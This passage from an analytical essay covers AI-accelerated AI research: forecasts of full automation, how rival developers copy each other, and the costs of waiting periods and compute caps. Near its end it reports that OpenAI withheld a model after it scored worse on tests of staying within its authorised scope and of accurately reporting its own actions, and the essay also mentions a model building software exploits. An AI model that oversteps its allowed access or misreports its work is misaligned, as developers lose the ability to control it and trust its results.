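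The table repeats the first two steps for other values in METR's range, assuming that methods and compute contribute equally at the start and that all of the acceleration comes from AI.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of improvement in methods | Gain in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Because of the squaring, a modest change in the estimated pace makes a large difference to the estimate of researchers' productivity. If the pace is 1.4, the figure with all developers' models included, Anthropic's staff would need to be only about three times as productive, and the poll result would look much too high. If the pace is 2, the poll result looks about right. The agreement between Cotra's figure and the staff's is therefore weaker support than it seems.

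A tenfold gain in this sense is a very strong claim. Cotra compares it to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. Even so, the average gain per point would not exceed the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues. With equal weights, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research effort, or at most about 7.5% per point when spread over 16 or more points. Anyone who thinks we have already passed the threshold has to argue that the most recent points added much more than the earlier ones, or that the return to research is well above 1.

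### A faster pace or a rising one

Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, and that staff and chips keep growing as they always did. If the index keeps rising by 20 points a year, the feedback has made progress faster without making it accelerate by itself. If it rises by 30 points the next year and 50 the year after, the speed-up is compounding.

A satisficing developer that stays at 10 points a year falls behind in both cases. But the gap in points caused by a single late start keeps growing only in the second case, as in the growth equation with *r* above 1.

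METR compares the pace before and after October 2025, so its comparison measures only one change and can't show whether another will follow. Some indirect evidence suggests that AI's contribution has been growing within the second period. METR thought that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025 and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration a year later. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues use an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November.

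Rapid growth over six months could be the start of compounding, or it could reflect the adoption of a useful tool. Companies gave agents more of their chips and staff learned how to use the agents, but neither trend can continue for long at the recent rate. OpenAI cannot repeat its hundredfold increase in the share of research compute that goes to coding agents.

AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability metrics it examined and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of training was enough to speed up progress, whether or not AI had done much of the research.

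A better test would track the pace over several model generations, along with growth in staff, experiment compute and the compute used to run the agents. If the pace kept rising faster than those inputs could explain, it would be hard to attribute the rise to adoption. Anthropic has much of this information, and METR has seen some of it, but the published data include too few points to distinguish a new steady pace from one that is still rising.

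### Forecasts of full automation

METR's estimate changed several prominent forecasts within days. Lifland and colleagues' forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had published its previous update less than three months earlier. In that update, even its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The new estimate put actual progress five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, which describes a very fast takeoff.

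On 10 November, all the authors forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance to AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Lifland and colleagues reached their dates for the superhuman researcher by several routes:

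| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
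| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods extend a trend linearly or exponentially, without assuming that AI speeds up research any further. Two of them still give a date of 2027 for full automation. It could therefore come soon even if the current speed-up does not compound. What happens after that would depend on the return to research and the supply of chips.

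The February date does include further acceleration, but it is based only on the model runs that reach 1.7 by November, an outcome to which the model had given a very low probability. An attempt to explain why the model had been wrong reached no strong conclusions. When the runs also had to match the slower pace of May, the predicted date moved later.

Cotra's title refers to an acceleration that is already happening. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz largely agrees about the direction but found the METR result unsurprising, because the companies had been saying much the same. Others had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

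Earlier forecasts were also more cautious, though they were about different outcomes. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR pilot study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028.

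Part of the disagreement is about which abilities current measurements cover. The ECI and METR's headline measure both concern tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that agents will make fast progress of the kind benchmarks measure but remain less effective at major breakthroughs, such as a model that learns efficiently in unfamiliar settings. In mid-2026, Anthropic likewise found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals.

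The gap in research judgment may be closing too. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, and no published figure measures how quickly AI is improving at choosing projects.

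## Does copying let slower developers keep up?

The growth equation assumes each developer works alone. But real developers read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and train on the output of each other's models, so one that settles for weaker research agents can make up some of the lost ground by copying. Followers are currently only months behind the leading AI companies. Keeping up may become much harder if the leader's research speeds up and the followers' copying doesn't.

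### How far apart developers are

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a substantial sacrifice (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Most independent measurements compare proprietary models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of an open-weight model's weights and the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days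 behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag.

The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, so a shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the gap.

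Epoch AI, which has tracked the gap for longer, put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025, or about 7 points on its capabilities index, the ECI. For the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. Raschka's figures don't show whether this continued, because they use a different index and vary a lot between releases. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at launch, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175.

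Part of this variation comes from a cycle in which the frontier moves ahead and followers then close in. According to SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o that December, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5.

The lag also depends on the skill. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag in hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later one and a result for visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

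| Comparison | Lag in months | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 3 | October 2025 |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 | January–May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (UK institute) | 4–7 | August 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 | October 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 | September 2026 |
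| Chinese and American models, overall | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | 2023 to late 2025 |

In May 2026, Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents the release as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But the later measurements of hacking skills show a gap close to the lower end of Amodei's range. A model can catch up on general benchmarks and still be further behind in a particular skill.

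Followers may also look closer than they are if they train for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones, but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Two indices from the same testing firm can also rank models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 to Fable 5.1's 53 on Artificial Analysis's current rating, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

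scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. A backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap is the time lead, or how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. All the measurements above look backward. If the leader has just sped up and the follower hasn't, the true time lead is longer than they suggest.

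The measurements also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a leader would do its research with those private models. No published figure compares the research agents that rival companies use internally.

### A finished model or the ability to build the next one

A slower developer that copies a finished model gets a one-time gain in capability. If it also copies the methods used to build the model, it can progress faster, because it can apply those methods to its next model. The copied model can also speed up later progress if it is a good research agent.

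| Channel | Does it pass on a finished model? | Does it pass on the ability to build the next one? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | No | Partly: the follower still has to make the method work and train a model |
| Staff moves | No | Yes, as far as the new employee knows the methods |
| Distillation | Partly: selected skills | Little: the next advance has to come from the teacher again |
| Open weights | Yes | Partly: the model can do research, but its training data and recipe may stay private |
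| Theft of weights | Yes | Partly, as with open weights |
| Theft of training recipes | No | Yes, given enough chips |

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these channels could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. One of its examples is the reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

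Reasoning models spread even faster. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, several companies released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Merely learning that something is possible can persuade rivals to work on it.

A follower that immediately understands a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Even though they can copy, MiniMax and Z.ai still spend money on experiments to find out what works. The leader can copy too. Prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

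Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, but they tend to move to the companies that pay most. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some people move the other way, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

Epoch AI concludes that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A satisficing developer may be in a better position, because it could have as many chips as the leader and need copying only to make up for weaker agents.

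### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

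In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Z.ai, for example, allegedly extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build their models. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on the country's AI development.

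An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a measurement. The advisory describes what the companies took, but the amount of text doesn't show how much it improved their models.

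Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach a similar overall level of capability with several times less compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a threefold saving equals about a year of progress in methods, longer than most of the measured lags. Distillation could therefore explain much of why followers stay close, but Epoch AI's evidence is patchy and comes partly from narrow benchmarks.

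The student model also needs to be reasonably large. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. R1 scored 79.8%. To reason well in many settings, a model also typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so a slower developer still has to build the training environments and pay for the runs.

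Distillation can transfer some skills that matter for research. Reuters describes a project in which Chinese researchers trained a smaller model to coordinate a group of programming agents, using GPT-4o's plans as training data. But the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### Open weights and theft

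Open weights give a follower more than distillation does, because the follower gets the whole model and can modify it. They also limit how far behind a developer's agents have to be if it settles for good-enough ones. On 3 December 2026, any developer with enough chips could run an open-weight model that was only about three months behind the best public model in overall score.

This protection lasts only as long as somebody keeps releasing good models openly. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps the best ones closed. Meta has backed away from its commitment to open models, while other companies have moved towards openness, including Baidu after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

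A follower can also steal what the leader doesn't share. Stolen weights would give it a finished model immediately, while stolen recipes would help with later models too. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The benchmark gaps cannot show how much theft has helped followers keep up, because a successful thief has reason to hide the theft.

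### A model of catching up

A simple model shows how fast copying has to be. Let *L* be the leader's level of technology and *F* the follower's. The leader grows at rate *k* and the follower's own research at rate *k*′. Copying closes the gap at rate *δ*, which here has nothing to do with the *δ* in the Jones equation:

d*L*/d*t* = *kL*

d*F*/d*t* = *k*′*F* + *δ*(*L* − *F*)

Let *x* = *F*/*L* be the follower's level as a share of the leader's. Copying raises *x* by *δ*(1 − *x*) a year, while the leader's faster growth lowers it by (*k* − *k*′)*x*. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

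*x* = *δ*/(*δ* + *k* − *k*′)

Suppose *k* is 1.4, so the leader's technology roughly quadruples each year, and *k*′ is 1.0, so the follower's own research multiplies its technology by about 2.7. Without copying, the follower's share would shrink towards zero. With a copying rate *δ* of 1, it settles at 1/1.4, or 71%. At that rate, copying would close about 63% of the gap in a year if both developers stopped their own research.

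The table gives the share for other values.

| Leader's advantage in growth rate (*k* − *k*′) | *δ* = 0.5 | *δ* = 1 | *δ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 56% | 71% | 88% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 9% | 23% |

Copying keeps a slower developer from falling further behind only if it speeds up in proportion to the leader's advantage. If AI raises that advantage 25-fold, from 0.4 to 10, and copying stays at its old rate, the follower drops from 71% of the leader's level to 9%. To stay at 71%, it would have to copy 25 times as fast.

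The time lead hardly changes between these two cases. The follower is 2.9 months behind at 71%, where the leader quadruples its technology each year, and 2.6 months behind at 9%, where the leader doubles its technology every 23 days. As with the growth equation, the capability ratio can grow while the time lead stays steady. So if open-weight models are still three or four months behind a year from now, that won't show that copying has kept up.

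So far the model assumes that the follower can start copying every advance immediately. If it always works from what the leader had three months ago, perhaps because it has to wait for a release or train a new model, the results are much worse:

| | Leader's rate 1.4, follower's 1.0 | Leader's rate 11, follower's 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's share, copying without delay | 71% | 9% |
| Time lead, copying without delay | 2.9 months | 2.6 months |
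| Follower's share, copying three months late | 50% | 0.6% |
| Time lead, copying three months late | 5.9 months | 5.6 months |

The delay puts the follower exactly three months further behind in both cases. But it lowers the follower's level relative to the leader's by less than a third when the leader is slow, and by more than nine tenths when the leader is fast.

How far behind the follower ends up also depends on what it copies. Suppose the leader's growth rate is 11 and the follower's is 1. Ignoring the copying delay, the follower settles at 9% of the leader's level, or at 33% if the copied technology includes research agents that raise its own growth rate to 9. Stealing a finished model once helps much less. The follower would draw level with the leader, but if it could copy nothing else and its own research stayed slower, it would fall back to half the leader's level in 21 months with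 a growth-rate gap of 0.4, or in 25 days with a gap of 10.

The model is simplified. It assumes that a larger gap gives the follower proportionally more to copy, but very advanced technology might be harder to understand. It also treats technology as a single number, although a follower may be able to copy coding skill much sooner than research judgment.

### What slows copying down

A leader can delay copying by keeping its best models for internal use. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, and they may not know what it can do. In the model above, each extra month of delay lowers the follower's relative level by 11% when the leader's growth rate is 1.4, and by 60% when it is 11. Secrecy becomes more valuable to the leader as its research speeds up, though the leader also gives up the revenue from selling the models it withholds.

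Anthropic already tries to keep its research methods secret, as its redactions to METR's assessment show. METR says that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. But METR could still publish its main conclusions, so rivals know that a large speed-up is possible. That may be enough to make them look for it.

Companies can also make distillation harder. The security agencies recommended that companies detect suspicious accounts and share intelligence, and suggested secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios. It's too early to tell whether he is right. Kimi K3.1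 Pro came out after the September advisory with the shortest release-day lag of the five that Raschka lists, but Moonshot could have collected its training data long before.

Some advantages are hard to copy because they come from having customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might pull ahead in one area by training continuously on feedback from their users. A slower developer could learn the method but still lack the users to provide that feedback.

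Better security would mainly prevent theft. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic delayed its next model partly to better protect its weights. Protecting weights does not stop rivals from learning through publications, new hires or the answers of a model sold to the public.

Export controls limit what a follower can do with the methods it copies. A Chinese company may know how to train a better model but lack the chips to do it. Epoch AI thinks the gap between Chinese and American AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and because it is hard to expand chip production in China. Smuggled chips and rented cloud computing weaken the controls' effect, as does distillation, which partly replaces compute. In November, the US government announced further restrictions on chip sales. These barriers matter less to a satisficing developer in the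 United States, which can buy the same chips as the leader.

### What could speed copying up

The same agents that speed up original research could speed up copying. A follower's agents could read every new paper, write the code for each promising method and test it on a small model. Copying should be easier than original research, because somebody has already shown that the method works. If agents raised the copying rate as much as they raised the leader's advantage, the follower would keep its relative position.

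There is little direct evidence on how well agents reproduce frontier training methods. The nearest comparison comes from computer security. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the flaws they repaired. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An agent can thus reconstruct something valuable from a partial public record, even when it runs on an open-weight model.

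However, an agent can quickly find out whether an exploit works, while checking a training method requires slow and sometimes large experiments. Agents could therefore cut coding and debugging time to almost nothing without shortening the wait for experiments or the final training run. In the catch-up model, that remaining delay would put a slower developer further behind as the leader speeds up.

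The leader can also use its agents to copy others, and it has better agents and often more chips to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected this to change within a few years. It warned that the gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

A developer that settles for good-enough research agents can end up both slower at its own research and less able to copy others. It can avoid much of the loss in copying ability by using a better agent just for copying, either an open-weight model or a rented one. Renting from OpenAI or Anthropic may not be an option, because both restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. Those restrictions don't cover an open-weight agent, but its owner decides when to release the next version.

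## What does a developer lose by waiting or by using weaker research agents?

A developer can also hold back agents it already has. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It had also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and moved staff to security and monitoring. This is the closest any leading developer has come to choosing weaker research agents than it could have. Forecasters estimate that the 14-day wait would set Anthropic back about a month if the company kept the policy until AI could do nearly all white-collar work.

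### What Anthropic is holding back

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the terms of the 14-day wait, which applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars only its use for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Staff can use the new model immediately for safety research, security or products, while capabilities researchers carry on with the previous model.

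Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that they now need to slow down enough to work safely. He says a leading company has more influence over how its rivals behave, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period longer than the one Anthropic has adopted, starting at 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

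Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by then. According to The Straits Times, the extra time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

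Outsiders cannot easily check how much of a sacrifice this is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a delay after such a public announcement would be so egregious that someone inside the company would expose it.

### How much time a wait costs

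Research slows down during a wait, but it doesn't stop. Suppose a new agent would make research *x* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *d* days, the old agent gets as much done as the new one would in *d*/*x* days, so the developer loses:

*d* × (1 − 1/*x*) days

| Speed of research with the new agent, compared with the old | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
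| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days |

The step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would be close to the first row if each point on the capabilities index adds 9% to research, as in the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. A developer loses about a day by waiting once. But the loss recurs with every new model, and it grows if the improvements between models get larger.

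Häggström, who thinks 14 days is far too short, assumes six more generations of Claude before AI escapes human control, and no progress during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, which is the most they could add because he treats the old agents as useless. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind.

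The AI Futures Project published its own estimates on 1 December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

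The delay to the second milestone is longer because more new models come out before it, and each one has to wait.

Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A company that could exempt minor upgrades would lose less. A company that already spends two weeks testing each model before its researchers may use it would also lose less, because a 14-day wait would add nothing.

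The figures are also medians of wide distributions, and Gould and Bostock's results are not an independent check on them because they come from the same group's model. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) describes a variant of the model in which nearly all white-collar work is automated in June 2027 if AI quickly gets better at judging whether a good test result will be valuable in real use. If that judgment improves slowly, the date is February 2029. This one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, at least four times the delay from a 90-day wait.

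### Postponing a training run and moving staff

Lifland estimates from his modelling that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is longer than a two-week wait, but it happens only once, while the waits add up over many models. Research also continues during the delay, and the postponed run can use any methods found before it starts.

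The estimate would be too low if the next model were a much better research agent. If it made research 50% faster and arrived six weeks late, the formula above gives a loss of 14 days. A loss of 2 to 3 days corresponds to a speedup of only 5–8%, unless better methods make up for part of the delay.

The commercial loss may be greater than the research loss, because customers choose between the models they can buy now. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, after dipping below their offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

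Moving researchers to safety work may delay research as much as the wait does. Suppose a company moves a tenth of its research labour, and labour and experiments have equal weight, with σ = 1. Research then slows by about 5%, a loss of nearly three weeks over a year. The loss is smaller if agents were doing most of the work of the people who move, and those agents stay behind.

### Who can afford to wait alone

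If only the leader waits and no developer copies another, the leader's time lead shrinks by the length of its delay. The next table shows how much lead remains in this case when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. It subtracts Lifland's delays, 3.5 months for the 60-day wait and 5 months for the 90-day wait, from leads of different lengths.

| Lead at the start | After 14-day waits | After 60-day waits | After 90-day waits |
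|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Almost none | 2.5 months behind | 4 months behind |
| 3 months | 2 months | Half a month behind | 2 months behind |
| 6 months | 5 months | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 11 months | 8.5 months | 7 months |

A company that is three months ahead can wait 14 days and stay ahead. With Amodei's proposed legal waiting period, it would still be about a month ahead when AI research became fully automated, but it would lose the lead before the second milestone. This gives a company a reason to adopt a short wait voluntarily but ask for a law before adopting a longer one.

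The table probably overstates the loss where rivals depend on copying. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) points out that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. A rival that relies mainly on copying cannot get far ahead while the leader waits.

A developer that starts level with its rivals, or behind them, has no lead to absorb a delay. Waits of 14 days would put it only about four weeks further behind at the second milestone, but as in the growth equation, a few weeks may correspond to a large difference in capability by then. A 60-day wait would be a serious handicap.

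### When rivals wait too

If every developer has to wait equally long, all of them slow down and their order need not change. Suppose two developers are three months apart and technology doubles every six months, with all the feedback running through the agents. The leader is 1.41 times as advanced as the follower. A 60-day wait for both lengthens the doubling time to about 7.2 months. The follower is still three months behind, so neither developer has lost time to the other, but the leader is now only 1.33 times as advanced.

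If the rule covered only models beyond the current frontier, it would delay the leader but not a follower catching up. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes covering any family of models once one of its versions is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, provided it is above a minimum level of capability. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and for a set number of days could use that version only for safety testing. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90.

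Under annawang's rule, developers could continue training during the wait. If they had to stop, unused improvements in algorithms would accumulate, and progress might jump once training resumed. Developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Leading companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The AI Futures Project expects a long wait to reverse this order, so that the public gets a model before its developer may use it for AI research, and sees this as an advantage for society. But a competitor not bound by the rule might then be able to do research with the leader's newest model before the leader could.

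American law would not bind Chinese developers. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, a 60-to-90-day wait would reduce it to between 1 and 8.5 months, by Lifland's figures. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US can accept a slowdown because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, the American company could make up a five-month loss in under six months.

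If American companies did research almost twice as fast, as Parrack's figure implies, their lead should have grown steadily, but benchmarks show no such trend. Copying may have cancelled much of the advantage. In that case, the extra compute would protect the American lead only if companies also got better at securing their methods and models. Parrack sees time to improve security as one of the main benefits of slowing down.

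### Capping research compute instead

A government could instead limit the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

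That is more than twice the delay from a 90-day wait, because a cap reduces experiments and training as well as agents' work. A waiting period restricts only the agents, so if experiments are the bottleneck, it will slow progress very little, while a cap will slow it a lot.

A company that adopted such a cap alone would give up more than almost any lead developers now have over each other. If a rule binds everyone, the choice between a cap and a limit on which agents companies may use depends more on timing. A cap slows progress immediately, while a limit on agents has more effect as the agents improve, and the most when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project notes that people who doubt that AI progress will accelerate might accept a limit on agents because they would expect it to change little. Its August proposal was to allow only models that had finished training about nine months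 earlier, a far stricter limit than Amodei's.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be as good as limits on agents or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever is more feasible. Under either rule, somebody has to decide what counts as capabilities research. An auditor enforcing a cap has to categorize a company's computing jobs, while one enforcing a wait has to look at what people are doing with a particular model.

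A developer can do more safety research without slowing its capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources of compute for safety research, capabilities research and customer use. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In a scenario where developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving customers' compute to safety early on lowers the risk to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. The risk figures are assumptions of the model, but the comparison suggests that a developer could get much of the safety benefit by giving up sales, without falling behind in capabilities research.

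### OpenAI's cancelled release

OpenAI held back a model two months before Anthropic's announcement. It had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

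Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Both matter for a research agent. If an agent misreports which experiments it ran, its developer may spend weeks building on results that don't exist, so research could go faster with an older agent that reports honestly.

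In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, 2026) called it the latest frontier model and found it intelligent but worse than before in many practical ways. The cancelled release therefore made OpenAI's customers wait about a month longer than planned for an improved model, but the company stayed at the frontier.

We can learn much less from this case about what a developer loses by using weaker research agents. OpenAI cancelled a public release, but its researchers may have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra or something better. Nobody outside the company knows how good GPT-6.2 would have been without the setback, or when it would have come out. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, was also about to delay a training run, so it was not taking full advantage of OpenAI's setback.

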